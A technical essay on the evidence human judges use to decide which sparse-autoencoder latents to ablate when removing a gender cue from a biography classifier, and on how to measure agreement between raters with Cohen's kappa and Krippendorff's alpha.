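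This neuron was not unusual. Across the four sources, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, compared with 14% of the random selections. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons with no expected meaning. In BERT, then, a coherent list of top examples was poor evidence that a neuron encoded what the examples had in common.

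Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each source occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so a neuron's extreme sentences in one source may not resemble those in another. Second, sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the ten furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to it. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. The six annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

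The figures for BERT probably overstate the problem for SAE latents, because a latent is more likely than a BERT neuron to have a single meaning, and its judge sees which tokens triggered it, whereas the BERT annotators saw whole sentences. But judgments of latents still depend on the corpus, and in SHIFT the judges read passages from The Pile, not the biographies that the classifier sorts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that latents for biography tended to fire in the same Pile documents as latents for category labels, because these documents were Wikipedia articles with lists of categories attached. The classifier might instead have to sort a nurse's profile from a clinic's website, which differs from a Wikipedia article in style and content.

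Jiang and colleagues had a model answer the same questions in different tones and compared which latents fired. One of the latents that best distinguished the organised tone was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content". A judge who saw only that label would probably call the latent irrelevant to tone.

In SHIFT, an unsuitable corpus tends to make the judge remove relevant latents. If a latent's passages from The Pile are about something far from the task, such as song titles, the judge will call the latent irrelevant and ablate it. In the original experiment, judgments based on The Pile still made the classifier much more accurate, so these mistakes can't have done severe damage.

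A latent can even seem to have no examples. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested Gemma-2-2B latents that a public database listed as dead because nothing in its corpus had activated them. Prompts based on the tokens these latents promote activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the feed-forward ones. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after a start-of-text marker, so they reveal little about what the latents do in ordinary prose. Still, a judge who finds no examples in one corpus should not conclude that the latent does nothing. A latent on the shortlist must activate somewhere in the biographies.

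### Weak activations can matter most

Top examples come only from the high end of a latent's activation range. A latent that reaches 10 on its strongest passages may fire at 1 or 2 on thousands of others, and something different may trigger those weak activations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, mention latents whose magnitude encodes several concepts, and treat this as a defect of the dictionary.

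The classifier averages activations over a biography, so a latent's influence depends on its total activation there, including weak activations. A word that triggers the latent at strength 1 twenty times matters as much as a word that triggers it at strength 20 once. Weak triggers such as pronouns occur in most sentences of a biography, while a strong trigger such as the name of a medical procedure may not occur at all.

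The BERT study contains some evidence that gender is present in this gradual form. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences for each neuron into five groups by activation, from lowest to highest, and counted how often each word occurred in each group. By chance, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five groups 1.7% of the time. It did so for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single source, and for 1.9% in all four sources. The frequency of "she" changed steadily along 70 of the layer's 768 neurons. Because each sentence involves many concepts, the top ten sentences for such a neuron could easily share one other than gender.

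There is also a theoretical reason not to infer the rest of the range from its top. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, considered a unit whose activation ranges from f_min to f_max. Suppose someone knows both extremes exactly, along with the inputs that produce them, and wants to predict the activation on any other input. They can always guess the midpoint, which is wrong by at most

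(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that for any rule that predicts a unit's activations from its extremes, there is a unit with the same extremes for which the rule's largest error is at least half the unit's range. If a latent ranges from 0 to 10, someone who sees only its strongest and weakest passages can't guarantee a prediction closer than 5 on every other passage, or even a correct answer about whether each activation is nearer to 0 or to 10.

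The result holds for neural networks in general, even for someone who knows that the function is convex. The main exceptions are very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable. But the theorem is about guarantees that must hold for even the most awkward unit. Top examples can still be informative, because a judge reads several natural passages and knows that latents often follow the meanings of words. Geirhos and colleagues studied synthetic images that maximise a unit's activation, and they recommend using these to explore, not to confirm. The same advice suits top-activating passages.

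Ignoring weak activations causes false retentions when the strong ones concern the task. For example, a judge keeps a latent because of a few passages about nursing and never sees the pronouns that account for most of its influence. Ignoring weak activations can also cause false removals. If a latent fires strongly on obituaries and weakly on the names of university departments, a judge who reads only the obituaries will wrongly remove it. For gender, false retentions are probably more common than false removals, because words that mark gender are so frequent.

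### Gaps in what a latent covers

Activating examples also can't show where a latent fails to fire. One cause of these failures is feature absorption. SAE training favors using few latents at a time. If a specific concept usually appears with a general one, the SAE can use one fewer latent by representing both with the specific latent, so the general latent doesn't fire. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli et al., 2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that shrinks to cover only short words starting with S.

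Suppose a dictionary has one latent for women in general and another for the word "midwife". Most midwives are women, so the midwife latent's direction may include a female component, while the general latent doesn't fire on that word. Suppose also that the midwife latent's direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the classifier's weights, with 0.3 coming from the occupation and 0.2 from the female component. A judge sees passages about midwives and keeps the midwife latent. The judge also correctly ablates the general latent and may believe that the gender information is gone. But the female component still contributes its 0.2 wherever the midwife latent fires.

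Absorption therefore tends to cause false retentions, which are hard to spot because each decision looks right given the evidence. It can also cause a false removal when a latent that looks irrelevant has absorbed part of a relevant signal. For example, a latent for the names of particular hospitals might have absorbed part of the general signal for nursing, and a judge could ablate it as a list of place names.

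Feature splitting is more likely to cause false removals when the pieces look meaningless on their own. Klotz and colleagues describe how "striped belly", an attribute of birds in photographs, might split into one latent for stripes and one for the belly region. Together the two latents encode the attribute, but neither matches it well alone. In text, a dictionary might represent "registered nurse" partly through a latent that fires on "registered". That latent's top examples in The Pile could be about trademarks and voters, so a judge would ablate it.

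Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often latents have such gaps. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 activating passages and had it write ten new ones with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. They tested a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B, and most latents scored well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

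The new passages might have been bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which kind they were seeing. The annotators rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. A careful reader of the examples would therefore have expected the latents to fire on most of the new passages.

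The 6% figure may be too low for dictionaries as a whole. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stopped firing when the latent's own examples were shortened to about twenty tokens. These exclusions removed 79% of latents in dictionaries of this size, and the remaining ones may be simpler than average. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so moving to a finer dictionary to separate two attributes, as the criterion for mixed latents suggests, can create new gaps.

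A judge who can't repair absorption can still choose a dictionary with less of it. Narayanaswamy and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." during SAE training to break up concepts that usually occur together. With about 20 active latents per token, this raised the score on an absorption benchmark, where higher is better, from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma-2-2B. Allowing 160 active latents per token raised the scores more, to 97.4 and 99.2, without replacing any tokens. But with more latents active on every token, the judge may have more of them to interpret.

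### What triggers a latent and what it promotes

Top-activating examples show which inputs activate a latent. Ablating the latent removes its effect on later computation, and that effect can involve a different concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a unit that fires on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes words about war. Someone who read only the inputs would call it a business unit. The inputs and outputs together suggest that it represents war in a commercial setting, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

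To find out how common this is, they compared two descriptions for each of 100 SAE latents from Gemma-2-2B, one based on the passages that activated the latent and one based on the tokens it promoted. They chose latents for which both descriptions had passed accuracy tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the promoted tokens pointed to a broader concept than the passages did. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Passages alone therefore gave an incomplete picture of more than half of these latents, but they were completely misleading much less often.

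In the biography task, this kind of mismatch can cause either error. A latent might fire on phrases about education, such as "graduated from", but promote "she" and "her". A judge who saw only the passages would keep it as evidence about someone's career, which would be a false retention. Another latent might fire on the comma after a person's name but promote "RN", "MD" and "PhD". The judge would think it tracked punctuation and remove it, which would be a false removal.

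Promoted tokens are only indirect evidence about a classifier, since a classifier doesn't predict words. They still help a judge distinguish gender from work by giving a second view of what the latent's direction contains.

### Plausible descriptions that fail on new text

Whoever reads the examples sums them up in a description, such as "nursing vocabulary", and then judges the description. That description can be tested on text the reader has not seen. Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using descriptions that GPT-4 had written of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose descriptions GPT-4 itself had scored highest.

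For each description, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The neurons fired on 64% of the text that matched their descriptions (the precision). Huang and colleagues also searched a corpus for text that activated each neuron, and the description covered that text in 50% of cases (the recall). A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself", a gap that matters to someone looking for neurons related to gender.

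These descriptions had scored well because the scoring used the wrong examples. GPT-4's score came from ten passages per neuron, five of them top-activating and five random. Huang and colleagues show what this misses with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that reads "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but the score can only reflect this if one of the five random passages contains that number. If a share p of all passages contain it, the chance is

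1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For a number that occurs in one passage in a thousand, that is about 0.5%. A description that is wrong about half of what it covers would almost always get a perfect score.

Low precision and low recall mislead a judge in different ways. When precision is low, the latent does less than its description suggests, so ablating a latent for "female pronouns" may leave some female pronouns untouched. When recall is low, the latent also does things the description omits. If the description concerns the task, the omitted part may contain the cue, in which case keeping the latent is a false retention. If the description concerns something irrelevant, the omitted part may contain task vocabulary, in which case ablating the latent is a false removal.

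Neurons are harder to describe than latents, and language models have improved greatly since 2023, so these error rates should not be applied to current descriptions of latents. But current descriptions can still be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a latent that Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, described as concerning instructions for web development. Text written to fit this description did not activate the latent, because the latent responded to one programming language, Dart. Another method described a latent as responding to third-person singular verbs, when it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Tian and colleagues found in early trials that adding automated descriptions to the example passages made newly written text less likely to activate a latent, which they attribute to the descriptions being too general.

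Huang and colleagues also tested whether descriptions identify the neurons that affect the model's behaviour. For most tasks, changing the neurons whose descriptions matched a concept had no more effect than changing neurons chosen at random. SHIFT is partly protected against this problem because every latent on the shortlist already has an estimated effect on the classifier. But the judge still doesn't know whether the latent has that effect for the reason its description gives.

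### One latent, two verdicts

A hypothetical example shows how several of these problems combine. Suppose a latent's ten strongest passages in The Pile come from nursing textbooks and contain clinical phrases such as "the nurse administers". A judge who saw these passages would keep the latent. In the biographies, it fires at strength 10 on the same kind of phrase, but also at strength 1.5 on "she" and "her".

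Suppose the ambiguous set contains 1,000 biographies of nurses, all of them women. Fifty include one clinical phrase each, which activates the latent at 10, for a total of 50 × 10 = 500. Each biography also contains "she" or "her" four times, and each pronoun activates the latent at 1.5, for a total of 4,000 × 1.5 = 6,000. The pronouns account for 92% of the latent's activation and of its contribution to the classifier. The judge's conclusion depends on how the passages are sampled.

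| Passages shown to the judge | Clinical phrases | "she" or "her" | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten strongest in The Pile | 10 | 0 | Keep |
| The ten strongest in the biographies | 10 | 0 | Keep |
| Twenty from the biographies, drawn in proportion to activation | About 2 | About 18 | Ablate |
| Twenty from the biographies, drawn with equal chances | 0 | 20 | Ablate |

The judge's verdict changes when the sample includes weak activations from the biographies. Changing the corpus alone is not enough, because the strongest passages in the biographies are the fifty with clinical phrases, and the judge would still see only nursing.

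Keeping the latent would be a serious false retention. On the balanced test set, its total activation would average 6.0 for female professors and 0.5 for male nurses, so it would contribute twelve times as much towards a prediction of "nurse" for the professors. Ablating it loses some evidence from the clinical phrases, but other latents for nursing vocabulary can probably supply that.

### Sampling from the task and across the range

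The example suggests drawing most passages from the texts the classifier will sort, across all levels of activation. This requires no extra labels or data, since the training biographies are already available. Drawing passages in proportion to activation makes the sample reflect how much each trigger contributes. Tian and colleagues mixed ten top-activating passages with five drawn by this kind of weighting.

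Other recent studies also use examples besides the top-activating ones. Jiang and colleagues had a language model label each latent from ten activating phrases, chosen at random regardless of activation strength, and ten phrases that did not activate it. They also relabelled the 200 latents that differed most between two datasets before drawing conclusions, because they did not trust all the existing labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that uses up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Applied to the biographies, this procedure would produce ten clinical phrases and about twenty pronouns for the invented latent.

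A judge who saw that list would know that the latent has two triggers, but not which matters more. A sample that takes equal numbers from each level should therefore show the share of total activation for each passage or group of passages, which here would be 8% for clinical phrases and 92% for pronouns.

Task data can also mislead, because every nurse in the ambiguous set is a woman. Even a latent that responds only to "RN" will fire exclusively in biographies of women, so a judge who reads whole passages could mistake it for a gender latent and wrongly remove it. The highlighted tokens reduce this risk, as do passages from a general corpus, where some nurses are men. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets for any interpretation. For SHIFT, that means keeping a few examples from The Pile beside those from the biographies and looking further when the two sets suggest different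 interpretations.

### Near misses

Passages that do not activate a latent help show the limits of what it responds to, but random ones are usually too unrelated to distinguish between similar explanations. For example, a passage about a male nurse helps a judge decide whether a latent responds to nurses, to women or to female nurses, while a passage about football does not. If the latent does not activate on the male nurse passage, gender is probably involved.

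*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests descriptions using two kinds of passage where the latent is inactive. Some are random. The others are harder because a different latent with a similar direction fires on them. One language model writes each description, and another uses it to predict where the latent fires. The 100 latents whose ablation does the most damage are tested separately from 100 random ones. Separating them is a useful precaution for SHIFT, because a shortlist consists of latents with large effects, and descriptions that work for an average latent may not work for these.

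Near misses are also the best protection against the "2000 and 2001" problem. Random passages almost never reveal an error about "2001". When test passages come from everything the description covers, about half contain "2001", and the error is obvious after a few of them. A judge can also write such passages by hand. For example, before keeping a latent as "nursing vocabulary", the judge can run the model on ten short sentences that contain nursing words but no female ones.

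### Promoted tokens

The gain from showing promoted tokens is easier to measure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the latent while the model under study generated text, and did the same for two random latents. The description passed if another language model could pick out the described latent's text from the three, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

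For latents from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on top examples alone passed the input test about 57% of the time. Adding promoted tokens raised this to 67%. On the output test, descriptions from top examples alone passed 49% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those from promoted tokens alone. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best on both tests, improving on the best single method by 6 to 10%.

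The improvement on the input test is more surprising, because promoted tokens contain no direct information about what activates a latent. They seem to help a reader choose between interpretations that fit the passages equally well. Computing them takes only one matrix multiplication. But a third of the combined descriptions still failed the input test, which only requires a higher average activation on five sentences than on five others.

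Promoted tokens are less useful for latents in early layers and for attributes that no word expresses. For example, a latent that responds to position late in a long text may promote no recognisable tokens. So when a judge is checking for reliance on length, an uninformative list of tokens is not evidence that the latent is harmless.

### Minimal-pair edits

All of this evidence is correlational. Women's biographies differ from men's in many ways, and a latent that fires more on them may be responding to any of the differences. An edit can separate them. The judge takes a biography, changes one attribute and nothing else, and records the change in the latent's total activation:

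change = activation on the edited text − activation on the original

This applies the thought experiment behind the causal criterion to a latent instead of the true label. Two kinds of edit are enough for the biography task, changing only the gender and changing only the work. The average totals for the invented latent would be as follows.

| | Text uses "she" | Text uses "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's work | 6.5 | 0.5 |
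| Professor's work | 6.0 | 0 |

Changing the gender moves the total by 6.0, whichever job the text describes, and changing the job moves it by 0.5. A latent for "RN" and "nurse" would show the reverse. The judge doesn't have to guess from passages what the latent responds to, and doesn't need real biographies of male nurses.

Klotz and colleagues built such a test for image models. They matched latents to attributes that people had labelled, then created pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly was plain in one image and striped in the other. A matched latent should switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. Of the measures they compared, only this test and their own matching score reliably distinguished trained SAEs from SAEs with random weights. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but respond less well to the edits,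 so a judge who relied on correlation alone would have preferred dictionaries whose latents were less faithful to the attributes.

Text is easier to edit than images, but text edits can also go wrong. Changing "she" to "he" but leaving "née" or a women's college in place produces a text that is only partly about a man. A clumsy edit can also create unusual phrasing that activates latents for reasons unrelated to gender. And because latents have gaps, one that ignores a change of pronoun may still respond to first names, so a few edits without effect can't show that it is unrelated to gender. Edits provide the strongest evidence when they do have an effect. If changing only the gender reliably changes the activation, the latent carries information about gender, whatever its top examples look like.

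Judges can measure which evidence helps them most. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares several kinds of evidence about latents in image models: the top examples alone, top examples with the weakest ones, top examples with versions that amplify or suppress the latent, and all of these together. A language model sees one kind of evidence, then predicts which of two new images activates the latent more. The same test works with a human judge and pairs of biographies, where guessing would be right half the time. It needs no labels for gender or profession, because the correct answers come from the SAE's activations.

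A judge doesn't need every kind of evidence for every latent. At thirty passages per latent, the shortlist of 67 in the original SHIFT experiment would require reading about 2,000 passages. Promoted tokens and activation shares add little reading, so a judge can see them for every latent. Edits take more work, so they are best used on latents whose passages from the two corpora suggest different interpretations, whose promoted tokens don't fit their triggers, or whose weak activations look different from their strong ones.

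## How well people judge relevance, and how to measure their agreement

People can misjudge relevance even when they have good evidence. The main reason to think they can judge it well is the original SHIFT experiment, in which Marks and colleagues ablated 55 of the 67 latents on their shortlist. The table shows how often several classifiers' predictions matched profession, and how often they matched gender, on the balanced set, in per cent. A classifier that ignored gender would match it about half the time.

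| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Keyword method | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Label-informed selection | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Of the four groups (male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors), the worst group is the one whose profession the classifier identifies least accurately. For the keyword method, Marks and colleagues listed 20 words connected with the two professions, such as "triage" and "tenure", and trained a classifier that could use only a biography's similarity to each word. This classifier did worse than SHIFT on all three measures, so on this task judging latents worked better than listing relevant concepts in advance.

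The judges removed most of the gender cue. On the half of the balanced set where gender and profession conflict, the original classifier matched profession in 24.5% of cases. It did so in 84.5% after ablation and 91.1% after retraining. (Each share is the profession accuracy minus the gender accuracy, plus 50.) The gain from retraining also suggests that the judges wrongly kept few important gender features, since retraining on the ambiguous set would probably have increased the classifier's reliance on them.

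Without any gender labels, the judges also matched label-informed selection on profession and beat it on the worst group, 76.0% to 62.9%. This may be because label-informed selection also removed 55 latents. If fewer than 55 carried much information about gender, the rest of those it removed would have included latents that the task needed. But the 62.9% is inconsistent with the other two figures in its row. If the four groups are equal in size, those figures imply an average of 84.2% for female professors and male nurses. Neither group can exceed 100%, so neither can be below 68.4%, and the other two groups must be higher still. The judges' advantage may therefore be smaller than it looks.

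These results show much less about individual decisions. The judges were the researchers who had built the biased training set, so they already knew that gender was the cue. They report no second rater. Many of the 67 latents detected gendered pronouns or names, so they were easy to judge.

High overall accuracy can also hide mistakes, because latents overlap. The shortlist included a latent for science and academia. If the judges had wrongly ablated three minor latents for academic vocabulary, that latent could still have been enough to identify most of the professors. Ablating only 30 of the 55 latents might also have given nearly the same accuracy, in which case the result barely tests the other 25 judgments.

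### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

A second rater would show which of the 67 decisions depend on who makes them. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of latents on which two raters give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two raters who each marked 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant at random, without reading a single passage, would agree about 71% of the time:

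(55/67)² + (12/67)² = 0.674 + 0.032 = 0.706

Nearly all of this agreement comes from latents that both raters happen to mark irrelevant. Someone who marked every latent irrelevant would agree with a careful colleague even more often, on 55 of the 67 latents (82%).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance from how often each rater gives each answer. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and it is negative if the raters agree less often than chance. The person who marks everything irrelevant gets a kappa of 0, because pₑ is then 82% as well.

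The following invented ratings show how far the two measures can differ.

| | Rater B: irrelevant | Rater B: relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: irrelevant | 50 | 5 |
| Rater A: relevant | 5 | 7 |

The raters agree on 57 latents, or 85%, but they would agree on 70.6% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.851 − 0.706) / (1 − 0.706) = 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The low value reflects real disagreement about which latents to keep. Each rater keeps 12, but only 7 of these are the same.

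Kappa is also sensitive to the base rate, so two shortlists with different proportions of irrelevant latents can have very different kappas even if the raters disagree equally often. If both raters had marked about half the latents irrelevant and still agreed on 57 of the 67, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. If each rater had instead marked 66 irrelevant and kept a different one, they would have agreed on 97% of latents, but kappa would be slightly below zero. Anyone who reports kappa should therefore also publish the full table of answers.

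On a short list, kappa is imprecise too. Its approximate standard error is

√( pₒ(1 − pₒ) / (n(1 − pₑ)²) )

where n is the number of latents. For the invented ratings this is 0.15, so the 95% interval around 0.49 runs from about 0.20 to 0.78. A single shortlist can distinguish hopeless raters from good ones, but it can't show that one pair of raters is slightly better than another.

### Scales and larger groups of raters

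Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. That suits a choice between keeping and ablating, but not a scale from 1 to 5, where answers of 4 and 5 are closer than answers of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of latents that one rater scored i and the other scored j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. With quadratic weights, wᵢⱼ = (i − j)², so a disagreement between 4 and 5 has a weight of 1, and one between 1 and 5 has a weight of 16.

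Weighted kappa is the right choice when the scores themselves matter, but it can overstate how well raters agree on decisions later based on those scores. If the rule is to keep latents that score at least 4, a disagreement between 3 and 4 has almost no effect on weighted kappa but decides whether the latent stays in the model. It is then worth computing plain kappa on the decisions as well.

Both versions of kappa compare two raters who have each rated everything. Krippendorff's alpha also works for larger groups and for incomplete ratings, for example when five people each rate a different part of a long list and the parts overlap. It is

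α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same latent and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The disagreement can be all-or-nothing or can grow with distance, as in weighted kappa. For the invented ratings alpha is 0.50, almost the same as kappa. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used alpha to check a language model that rated the fluency of text, and found 0.77 across three runs.

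### Why agreement is not accuracy

When two raters disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. The ten disagreements in the invented table mean at least ten errors among 134 ratings, so the raters' average accuracy can't be above 92.5%. Agreement doesn't guarantee that any of the other ratings are correct, because both raters could be wrong about every latent on which they agree.

If the raters made their errors independently, and each was equally likely to be wrong about any latent, 85% agreement would imply that each was right about 92% of the time. But raters who read the same passages tend to make the same errors, for example when the top-activating passages are unrepresentative. In the BERT study, both annotators found patterns in most of the sentence sets for random directions.

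High agreement therefore rules out only one kind of problem. Low agreement reliably indicates that something is wrong, but it doesn't show the cause. The raters may have interpreted the latent differently or used different criteria for relevance.

### Ratings of interpretability

Most published ratings of latents measure whether a latent has a recognisable meaning, which is easier to judge than relevance. Having a clear meaning is different from being relevant, since a latent for commas may be irrelevant to the task and a latent without a clear meaning may carry information the task needs. But raters who can't tell what a latent responds to have no sound basis for judging its relevance, so these ratings give a rough idea of how many latents people could judge for relevance.

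In the ratings that Marks and colleagues collected, the 30 latents with the largest effect on the biography classifier averaged 81.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen latents. The judges in SHIFT therefore worked with latents that were unusually easy to interpret. This may be specific to the biography task, since so many of its latents detect pronouns and names. The 30 most important latents for a grammar task, matching a verb to its subject, averaged only 62.3.

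The raters were machine-learning researchers recruited from a Slack channel for people interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would vary more. Even these specialists often described latents by topic, such as "text about politics", and missed grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

This habit could cause either kind of error in a relevance judgment. A latent that fires on pronouns in medical articles looks like a latent for medicine, so a rater would keep it and leave part of the gender cue in place. A latent that fires on job titles, but most strongly in passages about football managers, looks like a latent for football, so a rater would remove it. Marks and colleagues suggest testing different instructions. It might help to ask raters what the highlighted words have in common before they consider the topic.

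The design of some other studies makes it impossible to measure agreement. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) compared a new type of SAE with the standard one. Raters saw latents in random order, without knowing which type of SAE they came from, and judged whether each was interpretable by answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Five raters covered 150 latents from one model, and seven covered 192 from another. With "No" counted as 0 and "Yes" as 2, the new type scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26.

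Only one rater judged each latent. This is sensible for comparing the average scores of the two types of latent, because every rater judged both types and a lenient rater would have raised both averages. It would work poorly for choosing which latents to ablate, because each decision would depend on a single rating and the rater's leniency would not cancel out.

For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), two of the researchers together reviewed 30 random latents from each SAE. They called a latent interpretable only if all of its 20 strongest examples, and random examples from lower in its range, followed a clear pattern. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, an average of 80% of latents met this standard, ranging from 60% in one layer to 97% in three others.

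The confidence intervals that Kissane and colleagues published for samples of 30 latents are wide. For the layer with 60%, the interval runs from 40.6% to 77.3%. These intervals account for sampling error but not for the raters' mistakes. Kissane and colleagues expect mistakes in both directions, with raters overconfident about some latents that have several meanings and failing to recognize some abstract ones. Because the two raters worked together, we can't tell from their ratings how often either kind of mistake occurred.

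### Ratings closer to relevance

A study from September 2026 comes closer to the relevance question. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes what triggers a latent, what the latent promotes and how the two are connected. To check its work, two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 latents from Gemma-2-2B, without seeing each other's answers or the agent's scores. They gave each explanation of the connection a plausibility score from 1 to 5. They also chose one of three labels for the relation between trigger and output:

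- "Equivalent" means that both express the same concept. One latent responded to construction materials and promoted "mortar" and "limestone".
- "Shift" means that the concepts differ but have a clear link. Another latent responded to tourism and promoted "Malibu" and "Kauai".
- "Break" means that nothing establishes a link. A third responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

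The raters' plausibility scores had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.841 and were within one point of each other for 92.5% of latents. When Liu and colleagues counted a score of 4 or more as a pass, the raters also agreed on 92.5% of latents, with a plain kappa of 0.826. They agreed on 70% of the relation labels, with a kappa of only 0.576.

Choosing a relation label is more like judging relevance, since it means deciding whether two concepts have enough in common to count as connected. Experts who largely agreed on whether an explanation was plausible still chose different labels for 12 of the same 40 latents. The two figures for the labels together imply that chance agreement was about 29%. With three labels, chance agreement can fall below a third only if the raters use the labels in different proportions. The two raters therefore seem to have drawn the boundaries between the labels in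 different places, and more evidence about each latent would not have fixed that.

The high kappas for plausibility may somewhat overstate how well people agree on relevance. The raters assessed explanations that the agent had already written, which is easier than finding a pattern from scratch. Liu and colleagues also chose the 40 latents to include low, middle and high scores, and raters agree more easily on a varied set than on one where most cases are similar. With 40 latents, the 95% interval for the pass-or-fail kappa of 0.826 extends down to about 0.64.

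Researchers often judge the relevance of latents by hand. To stop language models from producing toxic text, Goyal and colleagues ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through two models and collected the latents that fired most strongly or on the most tokens. They then read automated descriptions of these latents and discarded the ones unrelated to toxicity, leaving three to eight per layer for each collection method. They call such manual selection the norm in the field, but say it is labour-intensive and liable to miss latents for unclear or context-dependent toxicity. Any latent a rater misses at this step stays in the model, so the main risk is false retention.

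### Core and spurious units in image classifiers

The most direct evidence about relevance judgments comes from research on image classifiers. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) studied a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of 232 classes, Singla and Feizi selected the five units in the network's last hidden layer that contributed most to predicting the class, much as SHIFT chooses its shortlist. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, whether each unit responded to the main object, to separate objects or to the background.

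The workers saw the five images that most activated the unit, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images altered to activate the unit more strongly. They also saw a definition of the class and three typical photographs of it. They gave reasons for their answers and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each unit, and Singla and Feizi called it core if most of them chose the main object, and spurious otherwise. For example, fingers are spurious for the class "band aid" because they often appear with one but aren't part of it.

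By this rule, 160 of the 1,160 units (14%) were spurious. In SHIFT, the judges rejected 82% of the latents. Raw agreement is misleading in both cases because agreement by chance is high. For example, two people who each marked 14% of units as spurious at random would agree 76% of the time.

Taking the majority judgment of five workers removes a lot of random error. If each worker is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. A majority vote doesn't remove errors the workers share, such as those caused by unrepresentative images.

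*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes, giving 4,370 core and 630 spurious units (counting a unit once for each class). To test whether the five images were representative, workers checked whether the unit still responded to the same attribute in the 260 images of the class that activated it most. They confirmed this for 96.5% of the core units but only 86.8% of the spurious ones.

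The failure rate was almost four times as high for the units labeled spurious (13.2% against 3.5%). These rates concern what the units respond to, not whether the label "spurious" was right. But they suggest that raters who see only a few top examples have weaker grounds for rejecting a unit than for keeping it. If the same is true of text, the 55 latents that the judges in SHIFT rejected should have been checked more carefully than the 12 they kept.

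Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, relied on one main rater, a machine-learning researcher, who looked at ten directions in the network's last hidden layer for each of the 1,000 classes. The rater marked a direction spurious only if an image generated to maximise it showed mainly something other than the class object, the five training images that activated it most strongly consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly outside the class object. Each class took about 45 seconds, and the whole job took about 13 hours.

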